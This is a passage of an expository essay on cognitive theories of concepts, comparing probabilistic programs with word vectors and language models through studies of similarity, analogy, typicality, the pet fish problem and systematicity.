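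This is good evidence that the programs help this language model answer more as people do, but weaker evidence that it can handle novel situations. When the language model wrote a program for tug-of-war, its input included hand-written programs for canoe racing and biathlon, and canoe racing has nearly the same structure. The language model answering alone received only the story and the participants' instructions, so the examples may explain part of the advantage. Wong and colleagues found that their system relied heavily on its examples and could rearrange the parts it was given but had difficulty producing new ones. The third experiment, where the advantage was largest, had only nine stories.

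### Where the concepts are

Nearly everything in the finished program came from the language model, including the idea that a pulled muscle matters and the estimate of how much. A defender of vectors could say that the concepts are in the language model, and that the program is just something it writes down while working.

Tenenbaum accepts the first half of this. He treats the language model as a stand-in for associative memory. He compares it to how neuroscientists think the brain stores most long-term knowledge implicitly in its connections, to be assembled into explicit models when a task needs them. He says a language model is only one way to implement such a memory. Mice and prelinguistic infants also have models of the physical world, so the knowledge need not come from text.

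This changes the original proposal about concepts considerably. For Goodman and colleagues, part of having the concept STRENGTH is having a certain function. When a language model writes the program, the function may be different every time. One of the synthesized programs draws strength from a single bell curve, while another first assigns an athlete to a weak, average or strong category. The lasting part of the concept is the ability to write such functions, which is close to Piantadosi and colleagues' view that a concept is a vector from which a person can produce a definition. The remaining disagreement is whether people then get their answers by running something like the program.

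### Programs that run but are wrong

When a language model mistranslates a sentence, the program still runs and returns a posterior, but for a different situation from the one described. Wong and colleagues' system has little protection against this, because it accepts the first program that runs and returns an answer. When the researchers read the code, they found that the language model sometimes wrote in English that a team's speed was the average of its members' speeds and then left the average out of the program. Until they supplied functions for reasoning about time, the programs often mishandled injuries that affect only later matches.

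Even then the code needs careful reading. In the program for Kay, a function called `any_previous_time_inclusive` checks for earlier injuries. Its name suggests that it also counts the match in which the injury happened, although a comment in the code says that only previous matches should count. If the function does count that match, the program assumes that Kay won the first match at 70% strength and will overestimate how strong Kay is.

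Defenders can reply that a scientist can at least find the mistake by reading the code, whereas a language model's reasoning is hard to check. This doesn't help the reasoner, who has no one to read the code. People also misunderstand stories, but a theory of human reasoning should predict which misunderstandings they have.

Generating more candidate programs would help if there were a good way to choose between them. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate them with little extra computation, though it concerns code generation and proposes no theory of concepts. Suppose a language model has to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime and writes `0 + 2`. The method replaces the 0 with a digit chosen at random, weighted by the probabilities the language model gave to the other digits, and so can produce the correct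 `2 + 2` without running the language model again. This improved accuracy by up to 7% on tests of mathematics and coding. The randomness here represents uncertainty about which program to write, whereas in the tug-of-war program it represents uncertainty about the players.

The method could still be useful for modeling people. When the background became vaguer, people's answers changed, especially for canoe racing, but the answers from Wong and colleagues' synthesized programs hardly did. Varying numbers such as the 5% and the 70% would give more diverse programs with almost no extra computation, but it would leave their structure unchanged. Garg and colleagues also rely on a verifier to pick the best candidate, and a listener who has just heard about Kay's shoulder doesn't have one.

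### Whether stronger language models need the program

Llama-3.1-70B is far from the strongest language model, and Wong and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length before they answer. They expect such models to do better on these questions and to write better programs. The evidence for the program is a difference in how well two methods match people, and a stronger language model could erase that difference.

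Tenenbaum argues that language models' abilities are too uneven to be good models of human thought. His example is GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that in December 2025 got a perfect score on a difficult American contest for high-school students but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Later models may not have the same weakness. His argument from learning is more durable. Children and animals learn to understand physical situations from far less data than a language model needs. A language model that only has to translate can also be much smaller than one that does all the reasoning.

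Better answers would not necessarily be more like people's. In the sports experiments, people's judgments clustered around a few values, while the programs' answers were smoother and more uncertain. The language model on its own also gave sharply clustered answers, but often around the wrong values. People were as decisive as the language model and roughly as accurate as the programs, and neither method reproduced that combination.

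## Similarity, typicality and knowledge of features

Much of what psychologists know about concepts comes from simple questions, such as how alike two things are or how good an example of a bird a penguin is. If concepts are points in a space, the distances between them should predict people's answers. Word vectors look strongest on these questions, and the evidence for them is good, though there are some old objections.

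### Ratings of similarity

SimLex-999, a standard test of word vectors, contains 999 pairs of words and people's ratings of how similar their meanings are. The test is hard because it separates similarity from association, which vectors learned from neighboring words tend to mix up. Coffee and cups, for example, are associated but not similar. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a rank correlation of only 0.46 between the ratings and the similarities from FastText, a widely used set of static vectors.

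Xu and colleagues did much better with vectors from Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of the language model in Wong and colleagues' system. They gave the model a list of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word described, and then a new description followed only by an arrow. One description was "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". After 24 worked examples, the model supplied the right word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the vector at the final arrow as the model's representation of the concept. The description shows which sense of a word is meant, so the method avoids the trouble with words like "bat".

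| Test | FastText | Vectors for separate word senses | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with SimLex-999 ratings | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 43.5% | 49.7% | 52.4% |
| Sorting objects into categories | 77.9% | 85.1% | 90.6% |

In the odd-one-out test, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the others. Guessing would match their choices a third of the time. Because people don't fully agree, even an ideal model could match only about 67.7% of the choices. Llama's vectors scored a little over halfway between guessing and that ceiling. For the category test, Xu and colleagues averaged the vectors in each of 23 categories and assigned each object to the nearest average, which is the simplest form of prototype theory. Comparing each object with individual category members worked about as well, so the result doesn't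 favor prototypes over stored examples.

The vectors did worst where people had relied on color or texture. GPT-3's judgments of color words reproduce the color wheel, but the relation between red and orange doesn't determine what color a particular object is. Xu and colleagues cite research on people blind from birth, who infer much of what they know about color and whose knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. Text may record the colors of particular objects poorly or not at all.

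### Large, dangerous and fast

A single distance can't capture everything people know about how two things compare. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, recovered such separate comparisons from ordinary word vectors. They drew a line from "small" to "large" and measured how far along it each animal lies:

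$$\text{size}(x)=\frac{x\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert},\qquad s=\text{large}-\text{small}$$

The numerator is a dot product and the denominator is the length of s. Suppose that "small" is at (2, 5) and "large" at (6, 2), so s is (4, −3) and its length is 5. Suppose also that "safe" is at (1, 2) and "dangerous" at (4, 6), which gives a danger line of (3, 4), also with length 5. With invented positions for three animals, the two projections are:

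| | Position | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 2) | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| horse | (5, 1) | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| tiger | (7, 4) | 3.2 | 7.4 |

The horse and the tiger are 3.6 units apart in the space, but only 0.2 apart on the size line. On the danger line, the horse is closer to the mouse than to the tiger. These lines work much like Osgood's rating scales, except that the positions come from text.

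Grand and colleagues used GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional vectors similar to word2vec's. They defined the line for each feature with three words at each end, such as "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences between words at opposite ends. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by speed, cities by cost and sports by danger. For each combination, 25 people rated the items, about 1,400 people in all. The median correlation between the items' projections onto the line and their average ratings was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. The correlation was as high as 0.94 for first names by gender, but it was −0.12 for professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors, and −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement among people explains little of the mismatch, because ratings from one half of the participants typically correlated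 at 0.94 with ratings from the other half.

Both ends of the line matter, since projecting onto "large" alone, without subtracting "small", gave a median correlation of 0.06. A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, might have produced the good results. In *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the study, Grand, Blank and colleagues checked this by removing the ten most extreme items from each successful combination. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but people's agreement with one another fell about as much.

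Xu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 70B and reached a median correlation of 0.82, but their method gave the model more help. The input included the two extreme cases for each feature, such as a whale and an ant for size, and an instruction to rate every item. The line then ran from the ant's vector to the whale's. Llama therefore computed a new vector for each animal from an input that already contained the question. This fits Piantadosi and colleagues' proposal that people transform a stored vector to suit the task, but it is less informative about where a stored concept lies before anyone asks a question.

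### Tversky's objections

Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) argues against the idea that similarity behaves like distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but similarity often isn't. Tversky asked 69 people whether they would rather say that North Korea is similar to Red China or that Red China is similar to North Korea, and 66 chose the first. People usually compare the less prominent item to the more prominent one, saying that a son resembles his father or that an ellipse is like a circle.

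Distances also obey the *triangle inequality*: the direct route from a to c is never longer than the route through b. Two things that are both close to a third must therefore be fairly close to each other. In Tversky's example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbors, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. Cosines have the same limitation. If the cosine is 0.87 for Jamaica and Cuba and 0.87 for Cuba and Russia, each pair is about 30 degrees apart. Jamaica and Russia can then be at most about 60 degrees apart, so their cosine can't be lower than about 0.5. Tversky thought his example cast doubt on the triangle inequality for similarity but didn't strictly refute it, because similarity ratings are not distances that one can simply add up.

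His alternative, the *contrast model*, represents each thing as a set of features:

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here A and B are the features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features stands out. The three terms cover the features that a and b share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. Suppose someone knows three features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and five that only China has, and that each adds 1 to f. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, North Korea's similarity to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and China's similarity to North Korea is 3 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

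In 2007 Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum found the same trouble in word association, the task of saying which word comes to mind on hearing another. According to Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, people's associations violated both symmetry and the triangle inequality, and the vectors of latent semantic analysis could not reproduce this. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum proposed a *topic model* instead. Such a model also learns from the words in documents, but it treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a probability distribution over words. It predicts an association by inferring the topic z from the first word and then the second word from the topic:

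$$P(w_2\mid w_1)=\sum_z P(w_2\mid z)\,P(z\mid w_1)$$

Suppose there are two equally common topics, with these invented probabilities for three of their words:

| | Baseball | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | 0.02 | 0 |
| bat | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cave | 0 | 0.04 |

"Pitcher" occurs only in the baseball topic, so the probability of "bat" after "pitcher" is 0.10. "Bat" leaves the topic uncertain, so the probability of "pitcher" after "bat" is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, a tenth as much. The probability of "cave" is 0.02 after "bat" but zero after "pitcher". The model therefore produces both of Tversky's patterns without anything added to account for them. The model belongs partly to both accounts of concepts. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* lists it with latent semantic analysis among the early distributional models, but its predictions come from probabilistic inference.

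Defenders of vectors can reply that Tversky's objections concern distance, and that a system can store vectors without comparing them by distance. Task-specific projections account for the Jamaica example. If people compare Jamaica with Cuba on a geographical line and Cuba with Russia on a political one, Jamaica need not be close to Russia on either. Tversky himself had a similar idea, that people first extract a short list of relevant features for each comparison.

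Asymmetric similarity requires a comparison that depends on the order of the vectors, such as dividing their dot product by the squared length of the first vector only. If North Korea is at (2, 1) and China, about which people know more, is at (5, 4), the dot product is 14. North Korea's similarity to China is then 14/5 = 2.8, and China's similarity to North Korea is 14/41 = 0.34. Language models also compare words asymmetrically, since attention matches one word's query with another word's key.

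These replies make the account harder to test. A theorist who can choose a new projection after seeing the data can fit almost any set of judgments. Grand and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the words for each line in advance, and the correlation of −0.15 for cities by cost shows that the account can fail such a test. The contrast model allows similar freedom, since the theorist chooses both the features and the weights.

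### Analogies as parallelograms

In 1973 the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson suggested that an analogy such as "king is to queen as man is to what?" forms a parallelogram in a space of concepts. The step from "king" to "queen" should be the same as the step from "man" to the answer:

$$D\approx B-A+C$$

Word vectors can be used to answer questions such as "king is to queen as man is to what?" by subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" and adding the vector for "man". If "king" is at (6, 1), "queen" at (6, 4) and "man" at (2, 1), the result is (2, 4), and "woman" should be nearby. With real word vectors, however, the word closest to the result is often one of the three in the question, and the method gives the expected answer only because researchers exclude those three.

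Chen and colleagues tested the idea against people's judgments of how similar two relations are, using ten kinds of relation. How well word2vec's difference vectors matched people's ratings depended heavily on the kind of relation. The directions of these vectors worked best for pairs of an agent and a tool, such as "farmer" and "tractor". They failed completely for synonyms, probably because synonyms lie close together and the small differences between them have no consistent direction. They also failed for opposites.

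Similarity judgments about relations can depend on the order of comparison, as Tversky found for countries. People rated the relations in "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" 4.76 out of 7 for similarity when they saw "angry : smile" first, but 2.36 when they saw "exhausted : run" first. In the first order, a person might think that angry people don't want to smile and exhausted people don't want to run. In the second, they might think that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make them angry. Chen and colleagues presented 500 comparisons in both orders and found significant differences in 77, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

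They also built 12 sets of three word pairs to test the triangle inequality. One set was "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". Nurses care for patients as mothers care for babies, and babies grow up as tadpoles do, but a nurse is not to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. On average, people rated the two good analogies in each set about 5.4 out of 7 and the bad one 3.0. The scores from Word2vec and GloVe did not differ reliably between the good and bad analogies.

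In a follow-up, *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths asked people to complete analogies in their own words. The parallelogram predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but a cruder rule that ignores which relation the analogy uses predicted the whole range of answers better. For "A is to B as C is to what?", this rule picks a word near C if A is closer to B than to C, and otherwise a word near B.

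People may be better at recognizing good analogies than at thinking of them. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had people rate a large sample of the answers. People rated the answers of five of the models slightly higher than human answers, by at most 0.18 points out of 7. For "diary is to person as crown is to what?", the models' answer "monarch" got 4.00 and the best human answer, "king", got 3.50. The models' advantage came mostly from the weak answers that a few people gave, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

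Answers that fit the parallelogram better in GloVe's space received higher ratings, but answers more similar to the third word did not. This was also true of the most common answers. The effect was modest, with a correlation between fit and ratings of 0.16 that rose only to 0.24 after Liu and colleagues adjusted GloVe's vectors to form better parallelograms. Similarity to the third word was still the better predictor of the full range of answers, for both people and language models. The parallelogram seems to describe part of what makes an analogy good, but it is a poor guide to how people come up with one. It may not describe how language models do it either, since their internal vectors predicted the ratings less well than GloVe's did.

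### Typicality without distance

A probabilistic program can produce graded typicality without any measure of distance. Suppose the function for birds always gives a bird feathers, and independently makes it able to fly with probability 0.9, a singer with probability 0.8 and small with probability 0.75. The probability that the function generates something with a robin's features is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. For a penguin, which has none of the three optional features, it is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005. If typicality is the probability that the concept generates such an example, robins are about a hundred times as typical as penguins. Membership depends instead on the probability that an animal with those features is a bird, which is 1 for both robins and penguins if only birds have feathers.

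Categories with vague edges need something more, such as the uncertain threshold that Goodman and Lassiter used for "strong". A child's car seat could be a borderline piece of furniture because people are unsure how much like a chair something has to be to count as furniture. Both treatments depend on features and probabilities that a theorist, or a language model writing the program, has to supply. Word vectors don't need anyone to supply these, which is their main advantage here.

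"Even number" is awkward for simple versions of both accounts. If closeness to a prototype determines both typicality and membership, then an atypical even number should be less even than a typical one, but 106 is exactly as even as 4. In a program, the natural function for EVEN checks whether a number divides by two with no remainder. It makes no random choices and returns true for both numbers, so it doesn't explain why people would rate 4 as the better example.

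Each side can repair its account by separating typicality from membership. A program could draw numbers at random, with small ones more likely, and keep only those that pass the membership test. If the probability of drawing a number n is proportional to 1/n, the program returns 4 about 26 times as often as 106, though both always pass. On the vector account, one projection of the concept could determine typicality and another membership. In both cases the typicality of 4 comes from what people know about numbers in general. A model that closely matches typicality ratings is therefore only weakly supported as an account of the rule for membership.

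### Differences between people

Most of these tests compare a model with average ratings, which may hide much disagreement between people. Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), asked roughly 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or one American politician, then answered them all again. People repeated their answer 88% of the time, but two people chosen at random agreed only half the time.

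Marti and colleagues then sorted people into groups with similar answers, using the same kind of random process as Church's reuse-or-redraw version of `mem`, which favors few groups unless the data require more. They estimated that the population has at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun's meaning. The chance that two people share a variant was between 14% and 70% for animals, and between 13% and 33% for politicians. People were mostly unaware of this, and usually expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

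Some of these variants may be different ways of approaching the question. One person might consistently compare animals by size and another by habitat, even if both have the same concept of a finch. In a second experiment that partly addresses this worry, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features and found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful, and they may also disagree about what counts as graceful.

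In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) used vectors to measure how people's concepts differ. They asked 125 people to define nine concepts in 100 to 150 characters each, and turned every definition into a vector with a neural network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. For each concept they calculated *sharedness*, which is higher the closer two people's definitions are on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ranged from 0.787 for PLANT to 0.847 for JACKET, and broad concepts such as PLANT, CLOTHING and GAME scored lower than narrower ones of the same kind. They also calculated *idiosyncrasy*, the share of the variation in these distances that comes from some people being consistently far from everyone else. It was between 65% and 73% for every concept, though some of this may reflect unusual ways of writing rather than unusual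 concepts.

The same people also chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of each concept, such as a tall oak in a wild forest or a small potted orchid for PLANT. Durstewitz and Buehler predicted that each person would choose the description whose vector was closer to that of their own definition. This prediction was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People repeated their own choices 89.3% of the time. Predictions based on someone else's definition were right nearly as often, at 60.6%.

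## Combining concepts into new thoughts

Questions about finches and jackets test concepts one at a time, but people mostly use concepts together, for example to think that a finch has landed on the jacket or that the jacket doesn't fit. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this ability rules out *connectionism*, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activation to one another, and that psychologists should describe thinking in terms of such units. The argument also counts against vectors, because a vector can stand for the pattern of activity over a set of units.

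### The argument from systematicity

The argument has five premises:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Having a thought means having a mental representation that expresses it.
4. The explanation must be that both representations contain the same parts, with the same meanings, in different arrangements.
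5. The representations in a connectionist network don't have parts in this sense.

If all five are true, the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where psychologists describe thoughts. But a network might still run a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits do.

The first premise is hard to dispute for sentences. Someone who had learned English by memorizing a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker can say one but not the other. If understanding a sentence means having the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that the same is true of animals, though they did not present this as a finding. They doubted that any animal could learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but be unable to learn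 to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

The premise is weaker for reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that inferences with the same logical form would generally go together, so that anyone who could draw a conclusion from "John and Mary went to the store" could also draw it from the same sentence with Susan added. But in Peter Wason's selection task, where people choose which cards they would have to turn over to check a rule, most people fail if the rule is about letters and numbers and succeed if it is about under-age drinking, even though the logical form is the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute people's trouble with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" to limited memory and attention. That explanation works less well here because the two versions of the task are equally long.

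Critics have also attacked the fourth premise, arguing that having parts isn't enough. Suppose a program has the symbols JOHN, GIRL and LOVES, but its function for LOVES accepts only JOHN as the one who loves. The program's thoughts have parts, but it can't think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical type and that anything of that type can fill either place. This is a natural assumption for a language of thought, but much of their explanation depends on it, and a connectionist could ask to add an assumption too.

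The fifth premise was about the networks of the time. Some researchers had proposed storing the belief that John loves Mary as a set of features, such as {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. If someone also believes that Bill hates Sally, the set grows to {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}. The same set would also represent the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would fix this, but the system would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

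Tensor products, which Smolensky published two years later, gave networks parts that a system can recover, but they don't automatically avoid this confusion. If a system adds up the bindings for both facts, it gets the same matrix however the lovers and haters are paired. To avoid the confusion, it has to bind each whole fact to its own role, and this kind of nesting makes tensor products grow quickly.

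Fodor and Pylyshyn also require a part to mean the same thing wherever it occurs. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" expresses the same relation each time. It isn't enough for both relations to be transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but nothing about the speed of turtles follows from rabbits being furrier than Ferraris.

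This is a difficulty for language models, which compute a somewhat different vector for "slower" in every sentence. A defender of vectors has to say that some component of the vector stays the same and that the rest of the system responds to it. McCoy and colleagues' approximation of language models has this form. It uses one fixed vector for each word and each role, and it preserved most of what the models did.

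### Adding, multiplying and matrices

The simplest way to combine two word vectors is to add them. In 2008 Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata compared this with multiplying them entry by entry, using verbs whose sense depends on the subject. For example, a fire that glows is burning, but a face that glows is beaming. People rated how similar pairs such as "the fire glows" and "the fire burns" were in meaning, and a good method should give high cosines to the pairs that people rated highly.

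Suppose one dimension records contexts related to heat and the other records contexts related to smiling. Let "glowed" be at (3, 3), "fire" at (5, 1), "burned" at (4, 1) and "beamed" at (1, 4).

| | Vector for "fire glowed" | Cosine with "burned" | Cosine with "beamed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | (8, 4) | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Multiplying | (15, 3) | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Multiplying separates the senses better because it favors contexts that the two words share. In Mitchell and Lapata's experiment, the cosines from multiplying correlated with people's ratings at 0.17, compared with 0.04 for adding. Both correlations are low, although people's ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.40. Both methods ignore word order.

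In 2010 Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed representing nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices. They took the idea from formal semantics, where an adjective is a function that turns one noun meaning into another. To learn an adjective's matrix, their program collected the vectors of many nouns and of the phrases those nouns formed with the adjective. It computed the phrase vectors from the contexts in which the phrases appeared in text. The program then looked for the matrix that best turned each noun vector into its phrase vector. On phrases not used for learning, the matrices came closer to the real phrase vectors than adding or multiplying the adjective and noun vectors did.

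"Fake" shows why a matrix can do more than a sum. Suppose that "gun" is at (4, 1), where the first entry records contexts about shooting and the second contexts about toys and props. A matrix for "fake" could reduce one and increase the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

If "fake" were a vector such as (1, 4), adding it to the vector for "gun", (4, 1), would give (5, 5), which links a fake gun with shooting more strongly than a real gun.

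A transitive verb can work the same way, as a function with separate inputs for its subject and object, so word order matters again. But with 300-dimensional vectors, an adjective needs 90,000 numbers and a transitive verb needs 27 million, and a program has to estimate all of them from examples. Baroni and Zamparelli's proposal also brings word vectors closer to probabilistic programs, because a word represented as a matrix is a function that applies to other words.

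Negation and quantifiers are harder to handle. Negation changes whether a sentence is true, but word vectors represent what the sentence is about. "Not" occurs in sentences about everything, so its vector carries little information about any topic, and adding it to the vector for "dangerous" barely changes that vector. Learning a matrix for "not" doesn't obviously help, because people talk about dogs that are not dangerous in much the same contexts as dogs that are.

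Quantifiers are easy to write as functions. Goodman and Lassiter's program defines each one using the sizes of sets. "No players won" is true if the set of players who won has size zero, and "some players won" is true if its size is greater than zero. "Most players won" is true if the number of players is less than twice the number of winners. With 12 players, at least seven must win, because 12 is less than twice seven but not less than twice six. The same definition works for any sets, including sets of things that nobody has written about.

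Text does contain some information about quantifiers. In 2012 Baroni, Raffaella Bernardi and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of phrase vectors in which one phrase implies the other, as "many dogs" implies "some dogs". The classifier could then judge pairs with quantifiers not seen in training. But it had to learn the pattern from labeled examples, whereas in a program the implication follows directly from the definitions. These limits apply to methods that combine fixed vectors by a single operation. Language models, which pass vectors through many layers, handle negation and quantifiers far better.

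### The pet fish

Prototypes face a similar objection. A guppy is not a typical pet, since typical pets are cats and dogs, and it is not a typical fish either, since typical fish are more like cod and trout. Yet it seems to be a very typical pet fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised the problem in 1981. (When psychologists tested the guppy itself, people did not rate it as a better example of a pet fish than of a fish, but the effect does occur with other combinations.)

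*The Red Herring and the Pet Fish* (Fodor and Lepore, 1996) turned this into an argument against prototype theory. Concepts must be compositional, because otherwise nobody could explain how people form so many of them. Prototypes are not compositional, because the prototypes of PET and FISH don't determine the prototype of PET FISH. Concepts are therefore not prototypes. Fodor and Lepore considered it almost certain that concepts have no statistical structure.

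The guppy's high typicality does not by itself show this. Even adding vectors can produce it. If "pet" is at (1, 0), "fish" at (0, 1) and "guppy" at (1, 1), the guppy's cosine is 0.71 with each word and 1 with their sum. A probabilistic program gets the same result by conditioning:

```
(query
  (define animal (draw-animal))
  animal
  (and (pet? animal) (fish? animal)))
```

Suppose `draw-animal` returns a dog with probability 0.55, a salmon with probability 0.40 and a guppy with probability 0.05. A dog or guppy has a 0.9 chance of being a pet, and a salmon has a 0.001 chance. Conditioning on the animal being a pet gives dogs a weight of 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, guppies 0.045 and salmon 0.0004. Dividing each weight by the total gives the second column of probabilities, and the other columns work the same way.

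| | Prior | Given "pet" | Given "fish" | Given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Guppy | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

A pet is unlikely to be a guppy because so many pets are dogs, and a fish is unlikely to be a guppy because so many fish are salmon. A pet fish is much more likely to be a guppy, because dogs aren't fish and salmon are almost never pets.

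Conditioning also explains why combinations have features that neither part has. *Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton, 2017) describes a study in which some people listed features of single categories and their combinations, and others rated each feature's importance. Pets that are birds lost "cuddly", a feature listed for pets, and "fly south in winter", a feature listed for birds. They gained "live in cages" and "talk". Even if parrots and canaries are a small share of pets and a small share of birds, they can be most of the animals that remain after conditioning on both.

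### Where the guppies come from

A follower of Fodor and Lepore can object that the program solved the problem with knowledge that isn't in the two concepts, because the prior for guppies is part of the model of the world. If only one animal in 10,000 were a guppy and the functions for PET and FISH stayed the same, guppies would have a weight of 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009, salmon would still have about 0.0004, and the typical pet fish would be a salmon. Two people who mean exactly the same by "pet" and "fish" would therefore disagree about the typical pet fish if their priors for guppies differed this much.

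On a strict definition, that isn't compositionality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a complex expression in a compositional system depends only on its structure and the meanings of its simple parts, and can't depend directly on what the speaker believes. Vector addition doesn't meet this definition either, since the guppy's position at (1, 1) comes from texts about guppies.

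Goodman and colleagues answer that two kinds of composition are involved. People build up their knowledge of the world by composing functions, as when a team's strength depends on the strengths of its members. Running these functions generates possible situations. People also compose the meanings of words, which produces a condition that picks out some of those situations. "Pet fish" contributes the condition that something is both a pet and a fish, whatever animals there are. Applying this condition to a model of the world makes the guppy typical, so its typicality doesn't have to follow from the words alone. Goodman and colleagues note that the result can look noncompositional if one considers only one of these processes.

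It is less clear whether the chances of being a pet belong to the concept or to the model of the world. In the example, 0.9 and 0.001 are part of the function `pet?`, and on the formal version of the hypothesis that function is the concept. Someone who learns that a neighbor keeps salmon would then have a slightly different concept of a pet. If the numbers belong to the model of the world instead, the part that composes is a test with no probabilities in it, which is much closer to what Fodor and Lepore wanted. The semanticist Sutton takes a position between the two. He describes probabilistic prototypes that compose, but argues that they are a good basis for working out what a speaker has in mind and a poor account of what makes a sentence true.

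### Sports that are games

Another of Hampton's findings is harder to explain by conditioning. He gave 36 people a list of 43 activities and asked them which were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, the same people judged which were "sports that are games" or "games that are sports". They accepted 54% of the activities they had called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports. Some inconsistency is normal after four weeks, but people rejected only 11% of the activities they had earlier put in both categories.

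Conditioning can't produce this pattern, because anything that passes both tests also passes the test for being a game. Under conditioning, order shouldn't matter either, but people treat weapons that are tools differently from tools that are weapons. Judgments about "or" are also hard to explain this way. In one of Hampton's studies, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, but 90% said it was a fruit or a vegetable.

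Hampton's explanation is that people merge the two prototypes. Suppose that each concept has three features and that an item needs two of them to belong. The merged prototype has six features, so an item should need four. An activity with all three sport features but only one game feature isn't a game. It still counts as a sport that is a game because it has four of the six merged features, with its strong match to sport making up for its weak match to game.

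Adding two vectors lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other, because an item's dot product with the sum is the sum of its dot products with each vector. Vector addition handles word order and negation badly, but it is a fair model of a common human mistake. Merging doesn't explain why pet birds talk, and Hampton, like Goodman and colleagues, needs knowledge of the world to explain it.

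A defender of programs could borrow the uncertain threshold from "strong". On hearing "sports that are games", people might relax their standard for what counts as a game and accept activities they had rejected before. The model's fit to the ratings would have to justify this further assumption. The alternative is to say that the program describes how people should combine categories and that Hampton's participants made a mistake, but then the program no longer predicts what they do.

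### Networks that learn to combine

Thirty years after Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned its argument into a test. They trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they held back a random set of commands from training, the best network got 99.8% of them right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on all the other verbs in every kind of command. On "jump twice" and similar commands, the best network succeeded 1.2% of the time. These were small recurrent networks and the result is now dated, but it showed that a network can be highly accurate on familiar combinations and still fail almost completely on new ones.

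In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a network that did about as well as people on a related test. They used *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. In each problem, invented words stood for colored circles or for ways of arranging them. For example, suppose "zup" means yellow, "wif" green and "dax" red. "Fep" triples what comes before it, "blicket" puts the color before it on both sides of the color after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. "Zup blicket wif" then means yellow, green, yellow, and "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" means three red circles followed by yellow, green, yellow.

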